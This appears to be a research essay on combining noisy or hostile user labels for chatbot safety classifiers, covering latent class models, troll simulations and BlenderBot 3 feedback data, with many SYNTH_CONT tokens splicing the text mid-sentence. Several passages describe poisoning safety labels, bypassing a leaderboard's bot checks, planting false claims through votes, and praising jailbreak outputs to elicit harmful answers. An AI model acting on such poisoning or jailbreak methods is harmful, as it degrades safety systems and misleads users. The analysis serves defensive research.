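*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate people's error rates when nobody knows the right answers. It dealt with patient records, which contain measurement errors. The survey *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) calls the move from majority vote to such models a milestone.

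Ilagan brought the idea to safety labels from automated essay scoring, where several graders of differing strictness share the marking. He illustrates it with a small table of essays and grades. Here is the same pattern with messages and users:

| | User 1 | User 2 | User 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message 1 | unsafe | | safe |
| Message 2 | | unsafe | safe |
| Message 3 | safe | safe | |
| Message 4 | safe | | unsafe |
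| Message 5 | | safe | unsafe |

Users 1 and 2 agree on the one message they share, and user 3 contradicts them every time. Messages 1 and 2 therefore form one group, and messages 3, 4 and 5 form another. Labels in real tables are less consistent, so the developer needs a statistical model to group the messages.

Latent class analysis (LCA) is such a model. "Latent" means hidden, and the hidden thing is which of two groups, A or B, each message belongs to. As Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2020), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, explain, Dawid and Skene's model reduces to the standard form of LCA when there are two classes. It has a number for the share of messages in each group, and a transition matrix for each user, with groups A and B in place of the true classes. It also assumes that users' labels are independent once the message's group is fixed. The probability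 that a message belongs to group A is then

P(A | labels) = share(A) × Πⱼ P(labelⱼ | A) / [share(A) × Πⱼ P(labelⱼ | A) + share(B) × Πⱼ P(labelⱼ | B)]

where P(labelⱼ | A) comes from user j's matrix and Π means multiplying over all the users j who labelled the message.

The developer doesn't know the groups or the users' habits, and needs each to calculate the other. Expectation-maximisation (EM) gets around this by alternating between them:

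1. Guess each message's group, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct, and estimate the share of each group and every user's habits.
3. Use those habits in the formula above to get a new probability for each message.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

From the second round on, the guesses are probabilities, so step 2 counts each message partly in one group and partly in the other. Suppose four messages have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1 of being in group B, and a user labelled them safe, safe, unsafe and safe. Together they count as 2.0 messages from group B, of which the user labelled 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.1 = 1.8 safe, so the user's estimated rate of "safe" labels for group B is 90%. For group A, the same calculation gives 1.2 out of 2.0, or 60%.

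Dawid and Skene describe EM as slow but sure, but it only improves on its starting guess, so a bad start can lead to a bad answer. EM also often sets probabilities to exactly 0 or 1, as Pullin and colleagues point out. If a user happened to call all six of their group B messages safe, EM might set that user's probability of calling a group B message unsafe to 0. One "unsafe" label from that user would then rule out group B for a message, no matter how everyone else labeled it.

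Their software avoids this by starting with a mild belief about each user, equivalent to about eight imaginary labels per class, 60% of them correct. If B is the unsafe group, the estimate for this user becomes roughly (6 + 3.2) / (6 + 8), or 66%. More labels would move it further.

### How a liar's label helps

Ilagan gives an example of a fitted model in which 70% of messages belong to group A:

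| | Says "safe" about a group A message | Says "safe" about a group B message |
|---|---|---|
| User 1 | 0.91 | 0.14 |
| User 2 | 0.35 | 0.73 |

If group A is the safe one, user 1 is a helper and user 2 is a troll. Suppose user 1 calls a new message safe and user 2 calls it unsafe. Majority vote has a tie. LCA multiplies the numbers instead:

- safe: 0.7 × 0.91 × 0.65 = 0.414
- unsafe: 0.3 × 0.14 × 0.27 = 0.0113

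The probability that the message is safe is 0.414 / (0.414 + 0.0113), or about 97%. With user 1's label alone it would have been 94%, so the troll's "unsafe" label raised the probability that the message is safe. If the troll had agreed with user 1, the probability would have fallen to 88%.

Ilagan's figure gives user 1 a 0.91 chance of calling a group A message safe and a 0.19 chance of calling it unsafe, which add up to more than 1. His text also gives 91%, so 0.19 is probably a misprint for 0.09. If 0.91 were instead a misprint for 0.81, the answer would still be 97%.

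User 2 is a fairly unreliable liar, and a more consistent one would help more. Ghosh, Kale and McAfee, in *Who Moderates the Moderators?*, measure how informative a user is with a quantity they call competence:

competence = (2ψ − 1)²

where ψ is the probability that the user's label is correct. Competence is 1 for someone who is always right and also for someone who is always wrong. It is 0 for someone who tosses a coin. A user who is right 95% of the time and a user who is wrong 95% of the time both score 0.81.

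When the developer knows every ψ and the two classes are equally common, the best way to combine labels is a weighted vote in which each user's weight is ½ × ln(ψ / (1 − ψ)). The user who is right 95% of the time gets a weight of 1.47. The one who is wrong 95% of the time gets −1.47, so their labels count as votes for the opposite class. A user who is right 52.5% of the time gets 0.05, so their vote has little effect on the result.

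### Ilagan's experiments

Ilagan tested LCA on 200 messages from the collection behind SafetyMix. He assigned each message at random to five of 50 simulated users, so each user labelled 20 messages on average and 90% of the table was empty. Either 10% or 30% of the messages were unsafe, and either 50% or 90% of the users were trolls. The trolls corrupted either 80% or 95% of their labels, either by flipping them (trolls he calls "diligent") or by choosing at random ("lazy").

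These choices give 16 settings. In the first experiment, he trained a classifier on the labels that LCA or majority vote produced and measured its accuracy, with five runs per setting. In the second, he skipped the classifier and measured how many of the 200 training labels each method got right, with 500 runs per setting.

The next table shows how each kind of population should affect the two methods. The figures are derived from Ilagan's settings and are not his measurements. They don't depend on the share of unsafe messages.

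| Trolls | Labels they corrupt | Majority of five is right | Average competence of all users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, flipping | 80% | 64% | 0.59 |
| 50%, flipping | 95% | 50% | 0.81 |
| 90%, flipping | 80% | 13% | 0.41 |
| 90%, flipping | 95% | 2% | 0.81 |
| 50%, random | 80% | 92% | 0.43 |
| 50%, random | 95% | 88% | 0.41 |
| 90%, random | 80% | 74% | 0.12 |
| 90%, random | 95% | 63% | 0.08 |

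Ilagan's results match the last column well at the extremes. When 90% of users were trolls who flipped 95% of their labels, LCA was highly accurate and always beat majority vote. When the trolls instead chose 95% of their labels at random, LCA was highly inaccurate and sometimes did worse than majority vote. Both experiments showed the same trends.

Random labellers are hard to deal with because their labels carry little information. If 90% of users are trolls, about 58% of messages go to five trolls and no helper. If those trolls label at random, even a developer who knew everyone's habits exactly could do little better on those messages than answer "safe" every time. Ilagan concludes that diligent trolls are as valuable as helpers and that developers shouldn't remove them from the data. Keeping their labels differs sharply from the SafetyMix methods that delete a troll's labels, and it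 keeps all 200 messages for training.

LCA takes little compute. The second experiment took about 2.2 hours for 8,000 runs, or roughly one second per run, without a graphics processor. The first took about 12.1 hours for 80 runs with a graphics processor, because it trained classifiers. Cross-validation has to train classifiers just to find the false labels.

However, Ilagan lacked the computing resources to run any of the SafetyMix methods for comparison. He expects that a majority of consistent trolls would mislead cross-validation, since it also relies on consensus. This is plausible, but his experiments don't show that LCA is better in the milder populations that SafetyMix covers. A fair comparison would also give each method the same number of labels. Ilagan's 200 messages took 1,000 labels, and a developer could instead have collected one label for each of 1,000 different messages.

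Ilagan notes that he could have run the label-recovery experiment without real messages, because LCA ignores the text. The results therefore apply to any classifier and any subject, but only if users' habits are as regular as those of his simulated trolls.

### Two opposite answers that fit equally well

LCA sorts messages into two groups but does not determine which group is unsafe. In the example with two users, the developer could call group A unsafe instead. User 1 would then be the troll and user 2 the helper, 70% of messages would be unsafe, and the model would fit the labels exactly as well as before. More labels from the same users would not show which version is correct, because both versions would fit every new label equally well.

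Ghosh and colleagues use a different algorithm that makes the reason easy to see. For every pair of messages, they count the users who gave both the same label and subtract the users who gave them different labels. An honest user gives two insults the same label, and gives an insult and a greeting different labels. So does a user who always lies. If every user labels every message, the count for a pair is on average

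- the sum of all users' competences, if the two messages belong to the same class
- minus that sum, if they belong to different classes.

The algorithm collects these counts in a large table and computes the table's top eigenvector, a list with one number for each message. The numbers tend to be positive for messages of one class and negative for the other. But reversing every sign gives another valid eigenvector, which classifies every message the opposite way. A developer with no information about the users can't tell from the labels alone which classification is right, and can only guess.

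Ghosh and colleagues therefore assume that the developer knows one user who is right more than half the time, and choose the sign that agrees better with that user's labels. The developer doesn't need to know how accurate the user is, but the proof requires more messages if the user is only slightly better than chance. For a user who is right 75% of the time, it takes about 140 messages to keep the chance of choosing the wrong sign below 2.5%, provided there are also enough users overall.

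### Choosing between the two answers

Ilagan assumes instead that most messages are safe, so he calls the larger group of messages safe. This works however many trolls there are, as long as LCA has found the right groups. He argues that this assumption suits feedback on the chatbot's own replies, because any decent chatbot's replies should be safe more than half the time.

The assumption that most messages are safe is less secure when users write the messages, since trolls can submit as many insults as they like. The results suggest that about half of SafetyMix's training messages are unsafe, in which case the assumption would be useless there. Ilagan warns that small batches are also a risk. If 30% of messages are unsafe in the long run, at least half of a batch of 20 will be unsafe about 5% of the time. The mistake would be serious because it would reverse the label of every message in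 the batch.

Developers more often assume that most users are honest. The default settings from Pullin and colleagues initially give every user a 60% chance of being right. *The Extended Dawid-Skene Model* (2019) similarly starts EM from the assumption that nearly all labels are correct. This fit held-out data better than the best of 30 random starts and stopped the two groups from swapping names. If most users are trolls, though, assuming honesty leads the model to the wrong one of the two answers. Since accounts are easy to create, a public chatbot's developer can't rule out a troll majority.

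A developer can also pay a trusted person to label some of the messages. This need not cost much if the developer only needs to learn which of two groups is unsafe. Suppose LCA has put 95% of messages in the right group and the trusted person labels 95% of messages correctly. If that person labels five messages chosen at random, and the developer picks the answer that agrees with most of those labels, the developer will be right about 99% of the time. So it seems unwise to rely on either assumption alone when the developer can afford a few checks.

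More checks can also improve the estimates of users' habits. *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026) cites earlier work in which even small amounts of trusted data substantially improved estimates of labellers' quality. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used 400 human labels to set the starting values for EM when combining the answers of two language models. It also used a prior that assumed the models were mostly right, so developers can use the two methods together.

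A cleverer group of liars could create more than two consistent sets of labels. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) describes dishonest raters who rate as the reliable ones would if the messages were shuffled, so their ratings have the same pattern of agreement but are attached to the wrong messages. If fewer than half are reliable, the developer can't tell which raters are reliable without rating some messages personally.

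One solution is to look for large groups of raters who agree with one another. Most pairs of raters have no items in common, so the algorithm first fills in the missing ratings by looking for a simple pattern in the whole table of ratings. If at least 20% of raters are reliable, there can be at most five separate groups of that size. The developer can then rate a few random items and choose the group that agrees best with those ratings.

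The number of ratings needed from each user doesn't grow with the number of users, but it is proportional to 1 / (βα³ε⁴), where α is the share of reliable users, β is the share of items to accept as good, and ε is the loss of quality the developer will tolerate. With α = 0.5, β = 0.7 and ε = 0.1, this is about 114,000 ratings per user and, by a similar formula, about 480 for the developer, ignoring constant factors. Steinhardt and colleagues say the figure for users is probably not the lowest possible, but it is far more than a chatbot's users would supply.

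*Adversarial Crowdsourcing Through Robust Rank-One Matrix Completion* (2020) tests a method that, on several datasets, coped with about half of the workers being corrupted, which none of the methods it was compared with did. For safe/unsafe labels, the method in *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) needs at least five honest users with distinct habits, and could in principle tolerate any number of other users. In practice, the limit depends on what additional information the developer has.

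### Detective: learning whom to trust from expert checks

Expert checks cost money, so it matters which messages the experts see. *Fake News Detection in Social Networks via Crowd Signals* (Tschiatschek, Singla and colleagues, 2018) studies this choice for a social network whose users can flag news stories as fake. Facebook had introduced such a tool in Germany. The paper's algorithm, Detective, picks a few stories each day for an expert to check, and the network blocks those that turn out to be fake. The aim is to minimize how many people see fake stories, so catching one early counts for more.

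Detective describes each user by the probability of flagging a fake story and the probability of flagging a genuine one. LCA estimates the same two probabilities, but Detective learns them from stories that an expert has already checked. Detective also accounts for users who scroll past stories without judging them. Suppose a user looks at only 10% of stories and, of those, flags 90% of the fake ones and 10% of the genuine ones. A flag from this user multiplies the odds that a story is fake by nine. If the user doesn't flag the story, the odds fall by only about 8%, because the user probably never looked at it.

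Each day the algorithm goes through four steps:

1. For each user, count the flags and non-flags on stories that experts have judged fake and on those they have judged genuine.
2. Draw habits for each user at random from the range that fits these counts.
3. Treat the drawn habits as true, calculate the probability that each story is fake, and multiply it by the number of people who have yet to see the story.
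4. Send the stories with the highest results to the expert, block the fakes and update the counts.

Step 2 uses random draws because Tschiatschek and colleagues prove that relying on the best single estimate of each user's habits can fail permanently. For example, suppose one user is known to be slightly better than chance, and another is either always right or always wrong. An algorithm that uses single estimates can keep following the first user's flags and never send the expert a story that would reveal which kind the second user is. With random draws, the algorithm sometimes assumes the second user is always right and sometimes assumes they are always wrong, so it tests both possibilities and learns from the result.

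Detective's performance also provably approaches that of an algorithm that knows everyone's habits from the start. This guarantee may be uninformative until Detective has run for a very long time, because one of its constants can grow exponentially with the number of users. The experiments are therefore better evidence that the method is practical.

Tschiatschek and colleagues tested the methods on a real network of 4,039 Facebook users and 88,234 connections, but simulated the news and the flags. Each day 25 new stories appeared, about a fifth of them fake, and the expert could check five. Over 100 days, the expert could therefore check 500 of 2,500 stories. In the main experiment, a third of users were right 90% of the time, a third were wrong 90% of the time, and a third were right half the time.

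Detective did nearly as well as an algorithm that knew which stories were fake. It did clearly better than checking stories at random, or ignoring the flags and checking the stories that the most people had yet to see. It was still useful when few people judged the stories. In another test, Tschiatschek and colleagues removed the indifferent users and varied the ratio of good users to spammers. An algorithm that assumed everyone was right 60% of the time got worse as the share of good users fell, but Detective stayed effective even when most users were adversarial.

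The spammers in this test lie 90% of the time, so they are easy to decode, like Ilagan's diligent trolls. Results would probably be worse if most users labelled at random. The spammers also did not change their behaviour after the expert exposed them. Tschiatschek and colleagues call for studies with real users. They mention earlier research on LinkedIn in which only a few people were good at spotting fake accounts and stayed good over time, so Detective might find few users worth following on a real site.

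Each expert check also provides evidence about fewer users when the labels are for chatbot messages. A news story may reach hundreds of people, so a single check can give the developer evidence about all of them. In Ilagan's design, only five users label each message. If an expert checked 40 of the 200 messages, each user would have about four checked labels, too few to distinguish a troll from a helper who happened to get several wrong with much confidence. A developer in this position would do better to use LCA on the unchecked messages as well, with the expert's checks guiding the analysis.

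### Users who copy one another or lie selectively

LCA assumes that users make mistakes independently. Suppose a helper who is right 90% of the time calls a message unsafe, and three accounts that are each right 75% of the time call it safe. The helper's label multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by 9, and the other three multiply the odds of "safe" by 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. If the two classes are equally common, LCA gives odds of three to one for "safe". But if one person runs all three accounts and enters the same answer in each, the three labels carry no more information than one, and the correct odds are three to one for "unsafe".

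Using several language models as extra labellers doesn't guarantee independent labels either, because they learned from similar data and tend to make the same mistakes. *IFRS Compliance Verification* cites a 2026 result that correlated errors can reverse which label is most probable.

Ghosh and colleagues analyse users who coordinate their labels to do as much damage as possible. With b such users, the upper bound on the share of wrong verdicts rises by 6b divided by the total competence of the other users. If there are 100 other users who are each right 95% of the time, their total competence is 81, so five conspirators raise the bound by 37 percentage points. The real damage may well be much smaller, but the bound is reassuring only when conspirators are very rare.

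Some users may label honestly to build up trust and then lie about one message. LCA would give these users the same weight as helpers. Assigning messages to users at random gives some protection, because attackers must make up at least three of the five users who label the chosen message. This happens about 1% of the time if 10% of users are attackers, and about 16% of the time if 30% are. The protection disappears if users can choose which messages to label.

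Honest differences in strictness are easier to handle. If someone labels 30% of safe messages unsafe, LCA estimates that error rate and gives less weight to that person's "unsafe" labels, whereas a filter that counts disagreements might discard all of the person's labels. But LCA has only one pair of error rates for each user, so it can't represent someone who is lenient about one type of joke and strict about another. It averages the error rates across both types, and the other users' labels then determine whether the jokes are classed as safe or unsafe.

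### What the extra labels cost

Collecting five labels per message takes users five times as much work as collecting one. LCA is more accurate when fewer users label more messages each, but this gives each of those users more work. Ilagan's results improved when he assigned more users from the same pool to each message. They got worse when he enlarged the pool and kept the number of users per message fixed, because each user then labelled fewer messages. A popular chatbot with many occasional visitors is close to this second case.

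LCA also fails altogether without enough data. The software Ilagan used requires at least twice as many messages as users, because the model estimates two numbers for each user. His 200 messages could therefore support at most 100 users. The model also can't use people who gave the same label every time, and removing too many of them can leave too little data to analyse.

Showing the same message to several users also raises privacy concerns. Ilagan notes that users would be checking one another's work, and that the messages may come from private conversations with the chatbot. Someone who told a chatbot about an illness or a quarrel may not want five strangers to judge whether the message is safe. The developer could remove names and other details first, but this takes work and may remove the context that makes a remark offensive. Asking for labels only on the chatbot's replies would expose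 less, though a reply often repeats what the user said.

The developer also has to keep a lasting record of who gave each label. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026), which estimates annotators' reliability from overlapping judgments, used one dataset with a unique identifier for each person and one without. For the second, it used each annotation's position in the list instead, and it warns that this may make the estimates noisier. The record can use code numbers instead of names, but deleting the link between labels and people to protect their privacy would remove the evidence that LCA needs.

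## What happened with real chatbot users

SafetyMix's results depend on how closely its simulated users match real ones. The main public test on real people comes from two Meta chatbots. Meta put BlenderBot 3 on a public website in August 2022, and in *BlenderBot 3*, Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) announced a plan to filter its users' feedback with per-user methods. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) then used the conversations to train a successor, BlenderBot 3x. Both models are now far out of date, and people may treat better chatbots differently.

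The site was in English and open to adults in the United States. Users could give each of the chatbot's messages a thumbs up or a thumbs down, and choose a reason for a thumbs down from a short menu, where "rude or inappropriate" was only one option. They were judging the chatbot's text, whereas SafetyMix users label their own. Meta retrained the model in large batches instead of updating it during conversations, which left time to check the data first.

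### Finding bad messages in 81 conversations

Ju and colleagues ran the first test on 527 messages that users had written in 81 conversations. Three crowdworkers answered the question "Is the last message a good response?" for each message, and the majority answer decided whether it was labeled bad. The software's task was to find the bad messages.

These messages had no user labels to compare with held-out predictions, so Ju and colleagues measured trust using the score from a safety classifier from the earlier work by Dinan and colleagues. Per-example scoring used this score alone, while Soft PURR also used the same user's other messages.

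Soft PURR detected bad messages better than per-example scoring at various settings of the weight. Ju and colleagues conclude that their SafetyMix findings carry over to real data. That conclusion is too strong, because the test measured how well the methods detect bad messages, not false labels. Someone who insults the chatbot but votes honestly on its replies would count as a troll in this test, and a polite user who marks insults safe would count as a helper. Ju and colleagues compare the setting to gaslight trolls because they treat every message as if its writer had marked it safe, but no user had done so.

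The test does support one assumption behind per-user methods, that bad behaviour is concentrated in certain people. Shuster and colleagues also found that users who sent one unsafe message were more likely than others to send more. In the wider deployment, crowdworkers judged 31% of users' messages bad, but judged only 42% of those rude or inappropriate. Most of the others were off topic, ignored the chatbot or made no sense. A safety classifier is unlikely to flag such messages, but it still helped to find them, perhaps because it flagged abuse from the same users.

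The sample was small, with six or seven messages per conversation. Ju and colleagues also left out the combined method, which had done best on SafetyMix.

### How many users were hostile

Xu and colleagues analysed 227,637 conversations from the first three and a half months. They called a conversation adversarial if BlenderBot 3's safety classifier had flagged more than 5% of its messages. Adversarial conversations made up 26% of the total and contained 29% of the users' messages. Xu and colleagues summarise this as about 30% of participants.

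The paper describes the split as "relatively arbitrary", and the result depends heavily on the cutoff. The adversarial share rises to 42% of conversations at a 2% cutoff and 47% at 1%. The average conversation had 23 messages, so at the 1% cutoff one flagged message was nearly always enough to classify a conversation as adversarial. Even at 5%, one was enough in any conversation with fewer than 20 messages. Someone who quoted a slur to ask what it meant could have ended up in the adversarial group.

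The classifier was also unreliable on the deployment data, where its F1 score for unsafe messages was 51.4, compared with 93.6 on standard messages from the collection behind SafetyMix. This comparison is somewhat unfair because the classifier had already screened the chatbot's replies, so any unsafe replies left in the data were ones it had missed.

Still, users' messages did differ between standard and adversarial conversations. Crowdworkers rated 75.4% of users' messages good in standard conversations and 45.5% in adversarial ones. They found 4.8% inappropriate in standard conversations and 23.0% in adversarial ones, so most messages were not inappropriate even in adversarial conversations.

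The share of hostile users also depends on who uses the chatbot. Before the launch, Meta ran a small advertising campaign to test the system, and the campaign brought in far fewer adversarial conversations. After the press and social media coverage, many people wanted to talk about divisive politics or about Meta and its chief executive. The 30% figure therefore isn't a reliable forecast for other chatbots.

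### Whether hostile users voted honestly

Being rude to a chatbot isn't the same as lying about its replies. To check the votes, Xu and colleagues had three crowdworkers rate messages that users had voted on, and took the majority view. The table gives the percentage of the chatbot's messages that crowdworkers rated good:

| User's vote | All conversations | Standard | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
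| No vote | 82.5% | 84.8% | 76.6% |
| Thumbs up | 89.7% | 91.7% | 80.9% |
| Thumbs down: inappropriate | 45.8% | 44.0% | 50.0% |
| Thumbs down: off topic | 38.4% | 38.8% | 35.6% |
| Thumbs down: nonsensical | 53.2% | 54.4% | 48.2% |
| Thumbs down: other | 70.5% | 71.1% | 65.9% |

Crowdworkers saw nothing wrong with nearly half of the messages that users had flagged as inappropriate. Across all disliked messages, they rated about 49% as good, when each reason is weighted by how often users chose it. A thumbs down was still informative, since crowdworkers rated 82.5% of messages without a vote as good.

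An earlier check by Shuster and colleagues makes the dislikes look more reliable. Crowdworkers agreed with 79% of users' dislikes and 70% of their likes. However, a message counted as disliked if at least one of three crowdworkers disliked it, which made dislikes easier to confirm and likes harder.

Disagreement alone doesn't show that a user lied. Xu and colleagues found that votes were about as accurate in adversarial conversations as in standard ones. They infer that much of the feedback from hostile users may be "genuine, and not adversarial".

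A rough calculation supports them. Suppose everyone in the adversarial conversations had voted like a SafetyMix troll, flipping 80% of their votes, or had voted at random. If users are equally likely to vote on good and bad messages, crowdworkers should have rated these percentages good:

| Adversarial conversations | Messages with a thumbs up | Messages with a thumbs down |
|---|---|---|
| Actual votes | 81% | about 45% |
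| If all users flipped 80% of votes | 45% | 93% |
| If all users voted at random | 77% | 77% |

Most of the real voters were clearly not trolls, but a minority could have been. In standard conversations, a thumbs up roughly doubled the odds that a message was good, but in adversarial ones it raised the odds by only about 30%. If sincere users in both groups vote equally well, we can't tell from the totals whether this drop came from a few liars or many careless users. One in seven of the thumbs-up votes in adversarial conversations could have come from people who flip 80% of their votes, or more than half could have come from people clicking at random.

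The "inappropriate" flags are even harder to interpret, because the difference between adversarial and standard conversations depends on the cutoff. Crowdworkers rejected 50.0% of these flags in adversarial conversations and 44.0% in standard ones, which might suggest some extra lying. The figures are 46.8% and 44.5% with the 2% cutoff, and the order reverses with the 1% cutoff, to 45.6% and 46.1%.

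SafetyMix pairs hostility with false labelling, since its master trolls and gaslight trolls both write subtle insults and mislabel them. If the two are largely separate in real life, a developer who discards everything from abusive users will lose many honest votes. Those votes also cover some of the most useful messages, since crowdworkers found 2.4% of the chatbot's messages inappropriate in adversarial conversations and 0.59% in standard ones. These rates imply roughly 19,000 inappropriate messages in the adversarial group and 12,000 in the much larger standard group.

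However, these users were voting on the chatbot's replies. Someone who honestly reports a rude reply might still call their own veiled insult safe, and the deployment provides no evidence either way. As a precaution, when Xu and colleagues trained BlenderBot 3x, they discarded thumbs-up examples from users who had written anything unsafe. Software had assigned those thumbs-up labels, so this step protected the model from replies that users had provoked, whether or not anyone had voted falsely.

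### Filtering votes or buying labels

Xu and colleagues tested a filter, per-user removal, on 94,428 votes. On SafetyMix, this filter had done worse on average than both the combined method and Soft PURR. The team used the votes to train a reward model, a classifier that predicts whether people will call a reply good or bad. Developers then use the reward model to train the chatbot. For comparison, the team trained other reward models on 22,928 labels from crowdworkers.

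| Training data | Accuracy on good/bad replies | Accuracy on safe/unsafe messages |
|---|---|---|
| Users' votes | 80.7% | 79.4% |
| Users' votes, filtered | 82.0% | 79.7% |
| Crowdworkers' labels | 88.8% | 90.4% |
| Crowdworkers' labels and filtered votes | 89.2% | 87.6% |
| Crowdworkers' labels, users' votes and safety datasets | 87.5% | 98.2% |

Filtering closed 1.3 points of an 8.1-point gap between the users' votes and the crowdworkers' labels, and hardly affected safety. Some of the 1.3 points may be due to chance. If the test messages came from the 8% of crowdworker labels set aside for testing, there were at most about 1,800, so each score has a margin of error of nearly two points.

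The filter probably had little data on each user. Only 19% of conversations contained any votes, and those averaged just over two votes each. Unless many people had several conversations, most users' records were far shorter than the ten labels per user in SafetyMix, and even ten is few for judging someone. The filter may also have found few trolls because few were present. Sincere disagreement and careless clicks are spread over many users, so removing the worst users leaves most of these errors in place.

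The comparison also favours the crowdworkers. The good/bad test treated their own judgments as correct and included only messages on which all three annotators agreed, which are presumably the easier ones. For safety, they provided more examples of unsafe text because they labelled users' messages as well as the chatbot's. They found 10.3% of the users' messages inappropriate, but only 1.1% of the chatbot's. The votes covered only the chatbot's messages, so even honest voters could provide few examples of unsafe text.

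The safety scores are also hard to interpret because they come from Dinan and colleagues' standard test set, in which nine out of ten messages are normally safe. If Xu and colleagues kept that mixture and measured plain accuracy, a program that always answered "safe" would score 90%, well above the score from filtered votes and about the same as the score from crowdworkers' labels. In that case, only the version that included existing safety datasets would be clearly useful as a safety filter.

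Xu and colleagues also varied the number of crowdworker labels and measured accuracy on validation data, with and without about 80,000 votes from users:

| Crowdworker labels | Without users' votes | With users' votes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 80.7% |
| 1,931 | 82.5% | 83.8% |
| 3,862 | 84.3% | 85.8% |
| 5,793 | 86.2% | 87.2% |
| 7,724 | 87.1% | 87.0% |
| 19,312 | 88.8% | 88.9% |

Fewer than 2,000 labels bought from crowdworkers did better than 80,000 free votes from users. When Xu and colleagues had few crowdworker labels, adding the votes helped about as much as buying another 1,500 labels. Beyond about 7,000 labels, the votes made almost no difference. A developer with any budget should buy a few thousand trusted labels before putting much effort into filtering. Each label usually took three crowdworkers' judgments, so 1,500 labels require about 4,500 judgments, still a modest purchase.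 Filtering makes more sense for a developer who can't pay for labels at all, or who wants to know what users like rather than what crowdworkers approve of.

Crowdworkers rated 94.4% of BlenderBot 3x's replies good, compared with 85.3% for BlenderBot 3. This improvement doesn't show that filtering works, because BlenderBot 3x's reward model learned from crowdworkers' labels and safety datasets as well as users' votes. Experiments with a smaller version of the chatbot partly separate the effect of the votes from that of the other data. Its word overlap with replies written by experts was 16.52 before the new training, 16.78 after training with a reward model that learned only from users' votes, and 17.48 with the full reward model.

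Even the full reward model didn't make the small chatbot safer. In the most hostile conversations, a safety classifier judged 59.8% of its replies safe, down from 64.2%. Xu and colleagues separately trained the chatbot to change the subject only after unsafe messages, which raised the figure to 99.6%.

Chatbots can also learn from how people continue the conversation instead of which buttons they press. Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, tried this with 3.1 million BlenderBot messages, partly because explicit votes may be unreliable. They trained a classifier to predict the user's reaction to a reply, then had the chatbot write 20 candidates and send the one with the highest score. Choosing replies that were likely to get any answer raised the share of controversial ones from 17% to 24.5%, possibly because provoked users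 write back. This kind of feedback can therefore make a chatbot behave worse even when nobody is trying to corrupt it. Choosing replies likely to get a joyful answer of at least five words lowered the share from 17% to 8.5%.

### Deliberate mislabelling since 2023

No public dataset or study from 2024 to 2026 seems to measure how often chatbot users mislabel on purpose. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, found no research on how the average voter behaves on sites such as Chatbot Arena, so they couldn't estimate even the share of careless votes. Instead, they replaced 10% of 55,000 real votes with random ones, which moved two of the three chatbots they tracked by five places in the rankings.

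Zhao and colleagues also explain why the share is hard to measure. They gave four motivated students clear instructions and unlimited time to rate answers to open-ended questions, and the students agreed very little. So a vote that differs from other people's may be malicious, careless or sincere. Comparing voters' overall rankings of the chatbots might work better than comparing single votes, since overall rankings tend to be more alike.

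The limited evidence from Chatbot Arena is mildly reassuring. In a check of 160 comparisons reported in *Chatbot Arena*, users agreed with experts 72% to 83% of the time. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (January 2025) includes a note in which the site's operators said they knew of no attempts to manipulate the rankings. But they could easily have missed some. In October 2024, Zhao and colleagues used a program to get past the site's bot checks and cast votes, all of them ties to avoid spoiling the data. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) planted false claims in a language model through votes. Such attacks by researchers show what dishonest users could do, but they don't measure how common dishonest users are.

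Two studies of ordinary conversations are more relevant to the question, though both infer approval from users' next messages rather than votes. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on WildChat, a collection of conversations that people shared in return for free access to a chatbot. They noticed that some users complained when the chatbot had rightly refused a request. A language model found about 572 such complaints among 186,000 examples (0.3%).

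Correcting those few labels raised the share of sensitive requests on which the reward model preferred a refusal to an answer from 28.5% to 90.4%. But it also lowered the share of harmless requests on which the model preferred a helpful answer from 97.0% to 72.0%, so the corrected model favored refusals too much. The users' complaints all favor answering sensitive requests, and false labels do the most damage for their number when they are concentrated in this way. But Peng and colleagues didn't measure intent, and many of these users may sincerely have thought that the chatbot should have answered.

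Liu and colleagues found signs of more deliberate behavior in WildChat and in LMSYS, a collection of conversations from Chatbot Arena. In both, requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than requests chosen at random. When the researchers read the conversations, they found that users tended to praise the chatbot for going along with improper requests. In LMSYS, many of the requests that led to praise were attempts to get around the chatbot's safety rules, and users gave the praise to encourage more harmful answers. These users praised unsafe text on purpose, but they probably wanted more of it in the same conversation and weren't thinking about how a later model would learn from their praise.

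## Users who submit unsafe text and call it safe

Gaslight trolls send only subtle insults, like the remark about the peaceful head, and mark all of them safe. When half the users were gaslight trolls, no method that Ju and colleagues tested on SafetyMix improved on standard training, and most made the classifier worse:

| Method | Error | Implied misses per 100 blunt insults |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle removal | 5% | 10 |
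| Standard training | 21% | 42 |
| Soft bootstrapping | 21% | 42 |
| Flipping, per-example removal, per-user removal, combined method, Soft PURR | 28% to 38% | 56 to 76 |

The last column assumes that the classifier raised no false alarms, so missed insults account for the whole error. That should be nearly right, since no user in these runs marks a safe message unsafe. Per-user removal had the highest error, 38%, which would mean the classifier missed about three in four blunt insults. Without filtering, it would have missed about two in five.

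Researchers also use "gaslighting" to mean talking a model out of a correct answer during a conversation. In *Reasoning Models Are More Easily Gaslighted Than You Think*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) told three models that their correct answers were wrong, and average accuracy fell by 26 to 29 percentage points. That attack does not change the training data, whereas a gaslight troll corrupts the labels used to train a later classifier.

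### Why filtering made the classifier worse

Half of the 200 training labels are false in a gaslight run, and all the false ones fall on one kind of text. The counts below assume, as before, that half of the helpers' messages are unsafe:

| Text | Messages | Sent by | Marked safe | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small talk | 50 | Helpers | 50 | 0% |
| Blunt insults | 50 | Helpers | 0 | 0% |
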